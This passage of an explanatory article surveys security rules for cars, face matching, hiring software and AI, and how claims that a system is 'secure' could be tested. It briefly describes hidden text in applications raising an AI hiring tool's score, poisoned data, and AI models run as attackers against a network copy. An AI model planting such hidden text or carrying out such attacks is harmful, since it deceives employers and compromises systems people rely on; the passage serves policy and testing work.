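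The United States has no equivalent requirement for cars. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, though the agency can treat a security flaw as a safety defect. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. California requires makers of driverless cars to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks. Before selling a vehicle in the European Union, carmakers must satisfy officials that they manage cyber risks throughout its life.

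Federal agencies that use face matching must follow general information-security law, and police who handle FBI records must follow the FBI's security policy. That policy usually does not cover video from a city's street cameras. The rules are weakest for hiring software. General laws on data breaches and unfair business practices apply, but New York City's audits do not test whether hidden text can change a score. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to resist poisoned data and altered inputs once its postponed duties take effect.

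NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps with voluntary guidance. In August 2025 it proposed adapting federal agencies' existing security controls to particular kinds of AI, such as chatbots and agents. That December it published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

A rule requiring a system to be "secure" can be checked only if it specifies what the attacker knows, what access they have, and how much time and money they can spend. A vendor might claim that a skilled team with two weeks and full documentation could not raise an applicant's rank with text that a recruiter cannot see. A hospital might hire testers to run the best available model against a copy of its network 30 times. If every run failed, the model's true success rate would probably be below 10 percent. The result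 would need an expiry date, because Zero Energy withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two later models succeeded against it in every run they completed.
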